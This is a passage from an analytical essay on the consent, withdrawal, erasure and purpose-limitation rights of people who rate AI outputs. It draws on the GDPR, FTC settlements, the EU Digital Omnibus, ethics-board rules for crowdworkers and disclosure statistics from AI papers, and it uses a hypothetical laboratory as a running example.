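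All of these studies tried to remove facts or passages of text, so they matter most to someone like a chatbot user whose rated conversation included an address. An attacker could not extract a rater's preference for plain explanations the way they might extract an address, so a failed attack would not show that the preference had stopped influencing the model.

Even perfect unlearning might not give people what they want from it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe five mismatches between unlearning methods and the aims of policy:

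- Suppressing an output does not remove the training data behind it.
- Removing training data does not guarantee that the output will stop, because the model can produce something similar from other data.
- A model is not the same thing as its outputs.
- Its outputs are not the same thing as the uses people make of them.
- Removal and suppression can both damage abilities that nobody meant to touch.

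Bogen and colleagues think that suppressing outputs might not be a relevant remedy when the complaint is a lack of consent. A filter that stopped the coding agent from discussing weapons would do nothing for a pacifist who did not want to help build the agent. But part of the problem is easier to solve when the complaint is about consent. If the laboratory retrains without the pacifist's ratings and the new model still prefers the same answers because other raters did, the pacifist has no grounds to object. Bogen and colleagues say much the same about inferences drawn from data that other people properly agreed to share.

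### The right to erasure

The GDPR has separate rules for withdrawing consent and erasing data. Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Before they consent, the company must tell them that they can withdraw. Withdrawal does not make the company's earlier use of the data unlawful. Article 17 lets people have their personal data erased in several situations, including when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for using the data. The article has exceptions, including one for scientific research that erasure would seriously impair.

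These rules don't apply to many contributors, because the company, like Scale, chose a legal ground other than consent for processing their data. *Consent and its discontents* notes that UK Biobank does the same, even though its volunteers consented to take part.

Where Article 17 applies, it clearly covers a stored comparison that the company can link to a rater. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026) calls the article's application to a trained model's parameters "legally untested". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, declined in Opinion 28/2024 to treat every trained model as anonymous, so regulators must judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from a model.

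The UK regulator, the ICO, has been more direct about remedies. In its consultation, AI developers argued that retraining was impractical and that filters should be enough. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* says filters may not be enough because they "do not actually remove the data from the model". Organisations need a way to handle requests about the training data and, if the model contains personal data, about the model too. The regulator also accepts that the right to erasure is not absolute.

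That condition about personal data matters a great deal for raters. Nobody could work out what the pacifist preferred from a reward model fitted to 1,000 people's choices, so the model probably contains no personal data about the pacifist. If so, the pacifist's right to erasure would cover the dataset but not the model. A user has a much stronger claim to erasure from the model if it can repeat their conversation.

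Porter and colleagues, writing about medical AI, think that approximate erasure methods may be inadequate when someone withdraws consent, and that the developer may have to retrain or retire the model. European law on health data is less demanding in one respect, because opting out of secondary use under the European Health Data Space stops only future uses.

### Orders to delete models

Regulators can also require a company to delete a whole model, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The best-known US case concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts after promising to delete them. The company had also used some users' photos to develop face recognition technology.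 Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, the face data it had made without express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed wholly or partly with users' photos or face data.

The FTC reached similar settlements with WW International in 2022, over children's data in a weight-loss app, and with the camera company Ring in 2023, over customers' videos. In Europe, Opinion 28/2024 allows regulators to order a company to delete a model it trained unlawfully, if deletion is proportionate and a milder measure would not be enough.

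None of these US cases involved ratings of AI outputs. The words "wholly or partly" might cover a model trained with a tainted reward model, but a company would surely argue that the link was too indirect. The FTC was also responding to alleged deception or other unlawful conduct, so a rater who was told the truth and later changed their mind could not expect the same remedy.

Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue in *Forget Me Not?* that the remedy should match the seriousness of the wrong, which seems right here. Deleting the coding agent because ten raters left would discard the work of the 990 who stayed. Deletion would be much easier to defend if the laboratory had lied to all 1,000 about military customers, because it would otherwise keep the benefit of the lie.

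### Whether consent to something irreversible is valid

Some people might conclude that nobody can validly consent to AI training, on the grounds that valid consent has to be revocable and a rater cannot take back their influence on a trained model.

People often give valid consent to things that nobody can undo. A kidney donor cannot have the kidney back, but few would call the donor's consent invalid if the surgeon had explained this. Revoking consent can mean ending a permission or reversing what someone did under it. Donors can end their permission until the operation starts, but no one can reverse the donation afterwards, and the same is true of most things people consent to. Melham and colleagues' account of biobank withdrawal relies on the same distinction. The claim that irreversible training always makes consent invalid is mistaken because it treats the two senses as one.

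Laboratories can defend refusing a withdrawal because training, like kidney donation, can't be undone, but only if they told contributors this beforehand. Even then, the defense is incomplete. Unlike a kidney donor, who knows what the kidney will do, a rater accepts a permanent influence on systems that nobody has described, and so has more to lose from a vague explanation.

A trained model also differs from a completed operation because the laboratory keeps making decisions about it. Suppose the pacifist withdraws consent in March and the laboratory licenses the model to a defence ministry in June. Training is irreversible, but that does not excuse the licence, because the laboratory could have refused it without removing the pacifist's influence from the model.

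The laboratory could object that no company can let one rater in a thousand veto its contracts. This objection has some force for uses the rater originally accepted. If they agreed to a chat assistant, the laboratory may fairly keep running that assistant until it releases a replacement. For a new kind of use the rater never agreed to, the laboratory should build a version without their comparisons or wait for the next model.

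Medical practice often includes a waiting period when a decision is permanent. US rules for federally funded sterilisations generally require 30 days between consent and the operation. An AI laboratory could likewise hold new comparisons for 30 days before training on them, with little downside. The quick second thoughts in the CHRIS study suggest that many people who change their minds would do so during the wait.

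### What a withdrawal notice should say

*Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* recommends that raters keep the right to withdraw their ratings. It also recommends that consent terms for people in training photographs at least guarantee that their photographs will be left out of future retraining, and state what will remain. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025, it told users that turning training off would not affect training runs that had already started or models it had already trained.

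For its chat assistant, the invented laboratory could give raters this notice before they make a single comparison:

- You can withdraw at any time, as easily as you joined, without giving a reason. We will still pay you for work you have done, and the vendor will not learn that you withdrew.
- We wait 30 days before training on a new comparison. If you withdraw in that time, no model will learn from it.
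- After you withdraw, we will delete your comparisons from our files and tell any company that received them from us. We cannot guarantee that it will delete its copies.
- We will leave your comparisons out of every training run that starts after you withdraw, and refit our reward model without them within a month.
- We will not retrain our existing chat assistants. They will keep whatever they learned from you, and we cannot measure it or take it out.
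- Later models may learn from answers that those assistants wrote, so some of your influence may last after we retire them.
- We will keep offering the existing assistants for the uses you accepted, for up to two years. We will not offer them for a new kind of use.
- An outside auditor checks our training records against the list of people who have withdrawn, and publishes the result each year.

A company would probably want to drop the promise about new kinds of use more than any other. If it does, it should put this sentence in its place: "After you withdraw, we may still sell models that learned from you, for any purpose." Fewer people would accept those terms, but those who did would know what they could not undo by withdrawing.

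## How data protection law treats purposes not yet known

A company decides how much to promise in a withdrawal notice, but it must also meet duties under data protection law, including saying why it is collecting personal data. European law requires more than US law, but it does not generally require consent before a company trains on feedback, and it stops protecting people once nobody can link the data to them.

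### When feedback is personal data

The GDPR covers information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A rating stored under an account name clearly qualifies. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are information about both the candidate and the examiner. A rater who marks a chatbot's answers is in much the same position as the examiner. Conversations usually qualify too, because of what people reveal in them.

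Deleting names may not be enough to anonymize the data if demographic details remain. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's 1,000 raters come from 20 countries, and the file lists five age bands and two sexes. These details divide the raters into 200 groups averaging five people each, and some groups will probably contain only one person.

A comparison with no account, code or demographic details is much less likely to be personal data, provided its text identifies nobody. A comparison is harder to classify when the vendor replaces names with codes, keeps the key and sends the laboratory only the coded file. In September 2025 the Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors and sent some of the comments, under codes, to the consultancy Deloitte.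 The court held that opinions are closely linked to the people who express them, but that coded data is not necessarily personal for a recipient who cannot work out who those people are. Because the agency could identify them, it still had to tell them who would receive their comments. A vendor may therefore have to tell raters what kinds of client receive their judgements, even if the client cannot identify the raters.

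The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) takes a similar approach in draft guidelines from 2026. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) explains that under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another.

The codes that let a rater withdraw or refuse a later use may also be the reason data protection law covers the comparisons. Article 11 of the GDPR says that a company need not keep identifying information just to comply with the regulation. A laboratory could therefore delete the codes, which would remove the rater's only practical way to object.

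The GDPR also has geographical limits. It generally does not cover a Kenyan who rates answers for a US laboratory through a US vendor.

### Specified purposes and compatible ones

Article 5(1)(b) contains the rule of purpose limitation. A company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. The new purpose does not have to be the same as the old one. If the company has neither new consent nor a specific law to rely on, Article 6(4) requires it to consider, among other things:

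- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, particularly whether it is sensitive;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards, such as encryption or codes instead of names.

The company carries out this test itself. If the new use passes, the company must tell people about the new purpose before that use begins, but it does not have to ask for their consent. Most raters are currently told nothing, so even this notice would be an improvement for them.

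In a 2024 consultation on generative AI, the UK's ICO said that a developer who reuses a dataset to train another model must consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. People's reasonable expectations are an important factor in that decision. The ICO also treated developing a model and developing an application based on it as different purposes. It warned that a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model" would make it hard for a developer to explain what it was doing with people's data.

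The ICO's position is stricter than the usual terms of service, and it seems right. If "improving our models" were specific enough, the compatibility test would almost never be needed, because a company can describe nearly every new model as an improvement on the last.

The GDPR is less strict about purposes in scientific research. Recital 33 recognises that researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data, and states that people should be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the research follows recognised ethical standards. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves. Consent to an area of research is the GDPR's version of broad consent, and it might have helped LifeGene, whose volunteers had agreed to future research in a named field.

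### Whether building a model counts as research

If a laboratory's work counted as scientific research, the laboratory could ask contributors for broad consent, and under Article 5(1)(b) a later research use would be presumed compatible with the original purpose.

The current guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, adopted in April 2026 as a draft for consultation. It lists six factors: a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable results that the researchers share, independent and qualified researchers, an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to add to existing knowledge or apply it in a new way. Work that has all six is presumed to be scientific research. If any are missing, the organisation must show why its work should still count.

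A project can count as research even if a company profits from it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up that develops generative AI studies bias in such models with a university. An ethics board reviews the project, the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper, and the start-up may use the results commercially. In another example, a retailer analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing. This is not research, because the retailer shares nothing, involves nobody independent and has only a commercial aim.

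Training the coding agent falls somewhere between these examples. The laboratory's staff are qualified and methodical, and they may well be doing something new. But if they work without ethical review, keep their methods secret and choose their questions to suit a product launch, their work lacks several of the factors. The laboratory could cite Recital 159, under which research should be interpreted broadly to include "technological development and demonstration" and privately funded work. The EDPB also quotes that recital, but holds that the term must not go beyond its common meaning. Ordinary product training probably does not qualify as research, although the laboratory could run a genuine research project on the same comparisons.

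Even genuine researchers cannot ask people to consent to just "scientific research". The European Data Protection Board wants them to name a field, such as oncology or criminology, or an expected outcome. It also wants safeguards to make up for the missing detail, including up-to-date information about each project and, where appropriate, a time limit or an independent oversight body. By that standard, "AI research" would probably be too broad, while "research on how chat assistants explain medical advice" would probably be specific enough.

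UK law is now more permissive. A 2025 statute defines scientific research as any research that can "reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial.

### The coding agent and the persuasion model

Suppose the GDPR applies to the hypothetical laboratory, which can still link its comparisons to individual raters. The original purpose was to train a chat assistant. Training the coding agent is fairly close to that purpose, while training the persuasion model is far from it.

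| Factor in Article 6(4) | Coding agent | Persuasion model |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Fairly strong, since both carry out users' requests | Weak, since the aim is to learn how to change people's minds |
| Context | Raters would probably expect their work to improve later assistants | Few raters would expect anyone to study what sways them |
| Nature of the data | Choices between answers, mostly harmless | The same choices, which may reveal a rater's politics or religion when analysed person by person |
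| Consequences for raters | Small, except perhaps for raters who also work as programmers | Someone could use the findings to influence them |
| Safeguards | Codes and restricted access | Pooling all the raters' choices before the analysis |

The coding agent would probably pass and the persuasion model would probably fail, though the laboratory would have a better argument if it pooled the choices. A regulator might disagree with either conclusion.

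The presumption for research can reverse this result. If the laboratory studied persuasion with a university, obtained ethical review and published the findings, the law would presume that the use was compatible. The coding agent, which is much closer to what the raters had in mind, would still have to pass the test. The presumption makes some sense for privacy, because research must include safeguards, but it doesn't protect a rater who objects to persuasion research no matter who conducts it.

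Article 6(4) also leaves out many of the consequences that raters might care about most. It mentions consequences for the people whose data the company uses, here the raters, but not for the voters whom the persuasion model might mislead or the hospital whose computers the agent might attack.

The defence licence may not raise a question of compatibility, because the laboratory does not use the comparisons again when it licenses an existing model to the ministry. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR gives the raters no rights over the ministry's use of it. They would have a better case if the laboratory trained a new defence version on their comparisons.

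### Consent, contract and legitimate interests

Even when a new purpose is compatible with the original one, the company needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6, and the EDPB warns against confusing the two requirements. Companies that train on feedback are most likely to consider contract, consent or legitimate interests.

The contract ground covers data processing that is necessary to perform an agreement with the person. A vendor needs a rater's bank details to pay them and a record of the ratings it is paying for. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice interpreted "necessary" as objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. Training a coding agent is not indispensable to paying a rater for work they finished two years ago. The clauses that give clients all the rights in raters' work therefore do not give those clients a legal ground for every later use of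 personal data.

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Recital 32 rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes, so a training switch that is on by default does not produce valid consent if users leave it on. A company that uses such a switch needs another legal basis for training on their data.

The condition that consent must be free is the difficult one for paid raters. Under Recital 43, consent should not be the legal ground where there is a clear imbalance of power. European regulators have long doubted that employees can freely consent to most uses of their data at work, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. Raters are usually contractors, but one who suspects that refusing will mean fewer tasks has the same reason to consent.

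The EDPB's draft guidelines discuss payments to people who take part in research. Under the guidelines, compensation for lost earnings would normally leave consent free, but money that forms a significant part of someone's regular income is more likely to affect it. If an imbalance of power makes an organisation doubt that consent would be free, it should not rely on consent. If the same reasoning applies to raters, consent is less likely to be free for people who rate answers for a living than for those who do it for an hour a month.

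Legitimate interests is the ground that most easily allows training without consent. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests or rights of the people concerned must not override it. In its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the EDPB accepted that companies may be able to develop and deploy AI models on this ground, for example to build a conversational agent that assists users. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from relying on this ground to train AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. People have a right to object, although a company can sometimes refuse if it has compelling reasons.

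Under Opinion 28/2024, a company's interest must be clearly stated, real and present, not speculative. A company building an assistant can therefore claim an interest in that assistant, but hardly in a product nobody has thought of. Mentioning a use in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people reasonably expect it, according to the opinion. The opinion also suggests extra protections, such as an unconditional right to opt out and a delay between collecting data and training on it.

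The opinion expressly excludes the compatibility test, so a laboratory that wants to reuse old feedback needs other guidance on whether the new use is compatible with the purpose for which the feedback was collected.

For raters, the best arrangement may be for the laboratory to rely on legitimate interests as its legal ground and ask for their agreement anyway. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, an organisation may record people's agreement as an additional safeguard while relying on another ground. UK Biobank already does something similar. If the laboratory honoured every refusal, raters would have a real choice, and the laboratory would not have to claim that people who depend on its money can give consent as freely as the GDPR requires. But the law would not always require it to honour a refusal, so the contract would have to include a promise to do so.

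### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that included two easily confused laws. One amends the AI Act. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the Council, which represents the member states, gave it final approval in June 2026. It has been in force since July.

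The other would amend the GDPR and is still a proposal. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Earlier that month, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament to decide in February 2027. Companies have to follow the existing GDPR until an agreed text takes effect.

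The Council wants to add an Article 88bis that would expressly allow companies to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would create an automatic presumption that a company's interest prevails over people's rights. Cornelißen disagrees, because relying on legitimate interests already requires weighing the two. Cornelißen's reading seems more plausible on this point, but noyb is probably right that the Council's added safeguards mostly repeat companies' existing duties.

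Article 88bis might not change much for raters, since Scale already relies on legitimate interests to improve its customers' products. A company needs a purpose as well as a legal ground, so it would still have to say what it was collecting the data for.

A less prominent change, on coded data, could matter more. The Council would leave the definition of personal data alone but add an Article 25a. According to Cornelißen, coded data would then not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it, unless that party passes it to someone who can. This largely follows the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling. The article would give a laboratory that buys coded comparisons from a vendor more confidence that the GDPR does not apply to it, even if the vendor could identify every rater.

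The Council would also make it easier for companies to refuse requests for access to personal data that are unfounded or excessive. A European rater might be able to use an access request to find out which laboratory received their work, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that people who ask are generally entitled to know the actual recipients of their personal data. The European Trade Union Institute concluded in a study that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Muna Turki covered the study in a November 2026 report on *Digitaler Omnibus*, a coverage page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, and noted that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

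### Changed terms in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that limits companies to using data for purposes compatible with the original one, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In February 2024 it warned that a company might break the law if it started using people's data for AI training and told them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms.

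The FTC had brought such cases before. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, which sold reading programmes. The company had promised not to share customers' details, rented them out anyway, and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2023 the FTC accused the DNA-testing company 1Health, formerly Vitagene, of changing its privacy policy to allow wider data sharing without properly notifying existing customers or getting their consent.

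Anthropic largely avoided this problem in 2025 by asking existing users to choose and applying the new rule only to new or reopened chats.

The FTC's approach depends heavily on what the company said at the start. A company that has always told users it may use their feedback "to improve our models" can build a coding agent without changing its terms, so companies with the vaguest terms face the least risk. The GDPR, by contrast, treats the vagueness itself as a fault. The invented laboratory would face more risk in the US than many real ones because it named a chat assistant as the purpose. Its raters are workers rather than ordinary consumers, but the FTC said in 2022 that it would also use its powers to protect gig workers.

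California comes closer to the European rule. The test in its privacy regulations is whether a use fits what people would reasonably expect, or is compatible with the context in which the company collected the data. The state's privacy law has fully covered workers and contractors since 2023, but it protects only California residents.

### Purpose limits on the model itself

The defence licence exposes a gap in purpose limitation, which applies to personal data and may stop applying when training ends. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier propose closing this gap by requiring anyone who trains a model to define its purpose and use it only for that purpose. The limit would apply even if the model and its training data were anonymous. They are particularly worried that someone will reuse such models to score insurance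 risks or screen job applicants.

Under their rule, a hospital that trained a model to detect depression could not let an employer use it on job applicants. This would protect the applicants as well as the patients, even though the applicants supplied no training data. The rule would also cover the defence licence, because the laboratory would have to limit a model trained as a chat assistant to that purpose.

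The rule is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. If the laboratory defines the purpose as "answering users' requests", almost any customer's use will fit. If it lists every permitted use, it will forbid many harmless ones that nobody thought of, and a museum that wants the model to write captions will have to wait for an amendment. The laboratory could instead list forbidden purposes, as in the scope statement outlined earlier. Most raters probably object to particular uses anyway, since someone who refuses to work on weapons does not usually have a complete list of what they would accept.

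The limits could also apply to particular versions of a model. If the laboratory built separate versions for tutoring and defence, as it might under tiered consent, it could define a fairly narrow purpose for each, even though their shared base model has no such purpose. A regulator could then check each version's customers and contracts against its stated purpose, unless the laboratory had released that version for download.

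## What ethics boards review and what they leave out

Ethics boards review how researchers treat people. Unlike a data protection regulator, a board could therefore ask what raters know about later uses of their comparisons, even when the data no longer includes names. But most human feedback never goes to a board, and a board that does review it has little authority over what a model later does.

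### Which projects need a board

The Common Rule applies to institutions that accept US federal funds or have agreed to follow it, as Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) explain in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*. That includes most American universities. A company that trains a chatbot with its investors' money is usually outside the rule and can start collecting comparisons without an ethics board's approval. But companies that test drugs or medical devices must follow separate federal rules, and Maryland extends the Common Rule's requirements to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it.

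Facebook's "emotional contagion" study made this gap widely known in 2014. For a week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether seeing more cheerful or less cheerful posts changed what they wrote. Cornell University's board decided that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researcher had seen only the results. The journal that published the study later noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

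Even a university project needs review only if it is research on human subjects. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Tuning a product probably doesn't qualify, though it comes closer if the staff publish what they learned. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information through an intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses it. Any communication with the investigator counts as interaction. People can also be subjects without contact if an investigator obtains or uses private information that identifies them.

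Some research on human subjects is exempt from most of the rule. One exemption covers harmless tasks in which adults agree beforehand to take part and give spoken or written answers. Either the records must not readily identify them, or a leak must pose no reasonable risk to interests such as their finances, job prospects or reputation. Kaushik and colleagues warn that researchers cannot declare their own work exempt and that a board has to certify the exemption. The regulation is less definite about who decides, but HHS recommends that it not be the investigators. The rule's general consent requirements also do not apply to exempt research, so the board might never read what the researchers told raters about later uses of their data.

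If a university bound by the rule, rather than a company, had collected the hypothetical laboratory's 200,000 comparisons, its board would probably have decided as follows.

| Activity | Likely decision |
|---|---|
| Train a chat assistant on the comparisons | Outside the board's remit, if it regards them as information about the answers |
| Give half the raters new instructions and compare the two groups | Human subjects research, probably exempt |
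| Study which raters fall for which kinds of persuasion | Human subjects research, possibly with full review |
| License the finished model to a defence ministry | Nothing to review |
| Transfer the comparisons to a buyer | Nothing to review, unless the buyer plans research on raters it can identify |

### Information about raters and information from them

The decision on the chat assistant depends on the words "about whom" in the definition. Kaushik and colleagues distinguish information about a worker from information that only comes from one. In one of their earlier experiments, workers wrote questions for 15 cents each, and some earned another 15 cents whenever a question fooled a model. The researchers compared the two groups to see how the arrangement had changed people's behaviour, so the workers were clearly subjects. In another study, people each wrote seven truths and seven plausible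 lies, and the researchers related what they wrote to the writers' age and gender, so these people were subjects too. But a worker who marks the nouns and verbs in a sentence provides information about the sentence rather than about the worker.

Kaushik and colleagues regard workers of this last kind as extra research staff. Researchers often label small datasets themselves and hire workers to do the same task for large ones. Kaushik and colleagues argue that everyone who does the task should therefore be classified the same way, either as staff or as subjects. Researchers who label their own data are clearly not experimenting on themselves. And if supplying information that a study uses made someone a subject, members of every research team would be subjects, which Kaushik and colleagues call absurd.

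Ethics boards have not agreed on what counts as human subjects research. In 2022 Whittier College's board told researchers that interviews about things or policies, such as students' views on cafeteria menus, might not qualify. Loyola University's board asked only whether the researchers would publish the data and whether they had interacted with participants or seen identifiable private information about them. Under Loyola's test, nearly every published dataset of comparisons would need review.

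Shmueli, Fell and colleagues are the best-known proponents of the broader view. Kaushik and colleagues read their *Beyond fair pay* (2021) as suggesting that all crowdwork for machine learning is human subjects research. In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023), Hawkins and Mittelstadt attribute to it the more cautious view that the narrow US criteria often leave the workers' status unclear. The broader view has some support within the field, since the code of ethics of ICLR, a leading AI conference, gives annotators as an example of human subjects.

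The narrower reading fits the regulation better, because the broader one makes the word "about" redundant. But the broader reading has a practical advantage, because a board could quickly exempt most labelling projects and still catch the occasional one that asks people to read hundreds of violent messages a day.

The argument from symmetry is also weaker for preferences than for grammar. Any competent colleague would mark the same nouns, but a researcher who answers "Which reply do you prefer?" in place of a rater may give a different answer, because a preference is at least partly information about the person who has it.

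Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play, depending on what the laboratory wants their preferences for. They may extend the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for, in which case the designers are free to overrule them. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what their community thinks. Or, as a representative group, they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave.

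Raters who apply the designers' judgement on their behalf are much like staff, particularly if their instructions are to choose the answer that best fits company policy. Raters who represent their community are like respondents to an opinion poll, who are ordinarily research subjects. Raters with authority over the system do not fit the label of staff or subject, because they would have a say in the decision itself. The same rater may do all three jobs in a week, so a board cannot decide a rater's status from the job title.

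### How a study can avoid review

Kaushik and colleagues worry that researchers can avoid oversight without changing what they do to participants, and they describe two loopholes that allow this.

Research on workers may avoid ethics review when two teams divide it. One team pays workers to write examples for a language task, trains a model on them and publishes the examples with a code in place of each worker's name. This team may not need review because it has analysed only information from the workers, not about them. Another team then downloads the file and studies the workers. Geva and colleagues did this in 2019 with several public datasets. They found that models trained on some workers' examples did not generalise to examples by others, and they trained a model to predict which worker had written a text. They may not have needed review either, because they had not interacted with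 anyone or used names. If a single team had done all of this, a board would have had to examine it, including how the team treated the workers.

The coded file can be more sensitive than it looks. Kaushik and colleagues mention a project in which workers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies and researchers classified the offensive language. Someone could use such data to work out which workers were especially good at being offensive.

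Researchers still publish coded records. *MedFabric* (2026), a test of whether models can spot fabricated medical details, includes separate records for three annotators, labelled a, b and c. The team did not seek ethics review, reasoning that the work used published abstracts and posed no risk. That is probably right for the original task, but the file also lets others compare the three annotators.

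In the other loophole, a single team collects information both from workers and about them, but its first protocol covers only the analysis of information from them. The team then anonymises all the data and submits a second protocol to analyse the information about the workers. Each study may avoid review, because the first doesn't analyse anything about the workers and the second involves no interaction with them and no identifiable data.

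Kaushik and colleagues would deal with the two-team case by adding "releases" to the definition, so that it covers an investigator who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" the information. Anyone planning to publish a dataset that others could use to study the workers would need approval for the original collection, even if the dataset was anonymous. Later researchers could use the dataset without review as long as they did not try to re-identify anyone.

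This is a sensible change, and it would make a board look at how researchers treat workers before it is too late. But like data protection law, it would give researchers a reason to delete the codes that raters need to withdraw. It also would not affect a company that shares its comparisons only between its own departments, which is how a laboratory is most likely to reuse feedback.

When one team has two protocols, Kaushik and colleagues suggest that boards review the whole portfolio of related studies, including all the data the team plans to collect and every question it might ask. Because machine learning researchers often think of their questions after they have the data, they also suggest that teams and boards agree in advance on what would change a project's status.

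Portfolio review runs into the same problem as broad consent. If the portfolio is "improving language models", the board will learn little more than a rater would. Portfolio review would work better if specific uses triggered a new application. For example, the board could let a team train models freely but require a new application before anyone analyses the comparisons rater by rater. A computer system can enforce that rule by withholding the rater codes until the board approves.

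### What published papers disclosed

Hawkins and Mittelstadt counted how often researchers mentioned ethics review in papers that used crowdsourced workers. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, they found 143 such papers from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 15 disclosed review by a board and 12 disclosed consent. They made the same count at other venues, although the years differ. (Hawkins worked at DeepMind during the study.)

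| Venue | Years | Disclosed board review | Disclosed consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2018–2021 | 10% | 8% |
| ICLR | 2018–2022 | 5% | 3% |
| AI papers in Springer journals | 2018–2021 | 11% | 11% |
| CHI, a conference on how people use computers | 2022 | 42% | 41% |
| Psychology papers in Springer journals | 2021 | 72% | 72% |

Part of the difference comes from the type of task. About 95 percent of the psychology papers studied people's behaviour, compared with 15 percent at NeurIPS, where workers mostly evaluated model outputs. Ten of the 22 behavioural papers at NeurIPS disclosed board review. Of the other 121, which most resemble the collection of human feedback, five (about 4 percent) disclosed board review and only two disclosed consent.

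The type of task only partly explains which papers disclosed ethics review. Among papers with behavioural tasks, 73 percent of those in psychology disclosed it, compared with 45 percent at NeurIPS and none of the nine at ICLR. Half of the psychology papers without a behavioural task also disclosed review, though there were only 14 of them. Psychologists seem to be in the habit of asking a board for review before they start a study.

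These figures measure disclosure, and some researchers may have obtained approval without mentioning it. The figures are also out of date. In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist with questions about pay and ethics review. Within a year, disclosure of pay rose from 12 to 54 percent, while disclosure of review rose only from 18 to 19 percent. This may be because researchers could look up what they had paid but did not know whether they needed a board's review.

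Anyone who repeats the count should read the explanations on the checklist as well as the answers. *MemArena* (2026) answers "Yes" to the question about potential risks and board approval, but explains that the researchers did not seek review. A program that counted only the answers would wrongly record an approval.

### How some researchers handled it in 2026

Papers from 2026 show that researchers interpret much the same task very differently, though there are too few of them to show how common any practice is. *A$^3$Bench* (2026) did not count the people who labelled public videos as "subjects of research", because they were recording what happened in the clips. *TherapyGym* (2026) used two coauthors, both licensed therapists, and described the study as having no external human subjects. Both explanations fit Kaushik's view of labellers as staff.

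*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) says that its annotation was "innocuous" and so did not need approval. This confuses whether a study is exempt with whether it is human subjects research. A harmless study may well be exempt and still be human subjects research. For *FLARE* (2026), which also used annotators for labelling and quality checks, an institution decided that the work was exempt. The practical result was the same, but someone other than the researchers had presumably considered the question.

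Researchers do go to ethics boards when the material itself is upsetting. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), four temporary workers read potentially toxic posts for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks. The researchers obtained two separate approvals and had every worker sign a consent form. The risk of reading the posts prompted this review, and a project with pleasant texts but an alarming later use would not have raised the same concern.

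Employers may also see annotation as ordinary work. The lab members who labelled records for *PRISM* did so during paid working time, and the project had no separate board approval. Colleagues may find it harder to refuse than strangers on a platform would, and nobody outside the project checked whether the lab members could refuse.

The Allen Institute for AI uses one participation agreement for all its annotation projects on the freelance site Upwork. The agreement explains what data the institute may collect and how it may use it. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), by Balepur, Hamada and colleagues at the institute and two universities, tested a research assistant with people hired through Upwork. The job offer described the task and included the agreement, and anyone who accepted the offer also accepted the agreement. An internal review board approved the study.

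The organisation's standard agreement is much better than a contract that only transfers ownership. But participants could not take the job while refusing some of the later uses, and a single agreement for every project is unlikely to mention a use that a particular person would mind. The organisation could keep the agreement and add a line to each offer about uses it already expects.

The terms of withdrawal also varied. *DyadMem* (2026) had nine people check annotations full-time for two months. They knew the results would go into a benchmark and later experiments, and they could withdraw from any part they had not finished. The researchers did not submit the study to an ethics board, partly because the dialogues were generated and contained nothing about the annotators' own lives.

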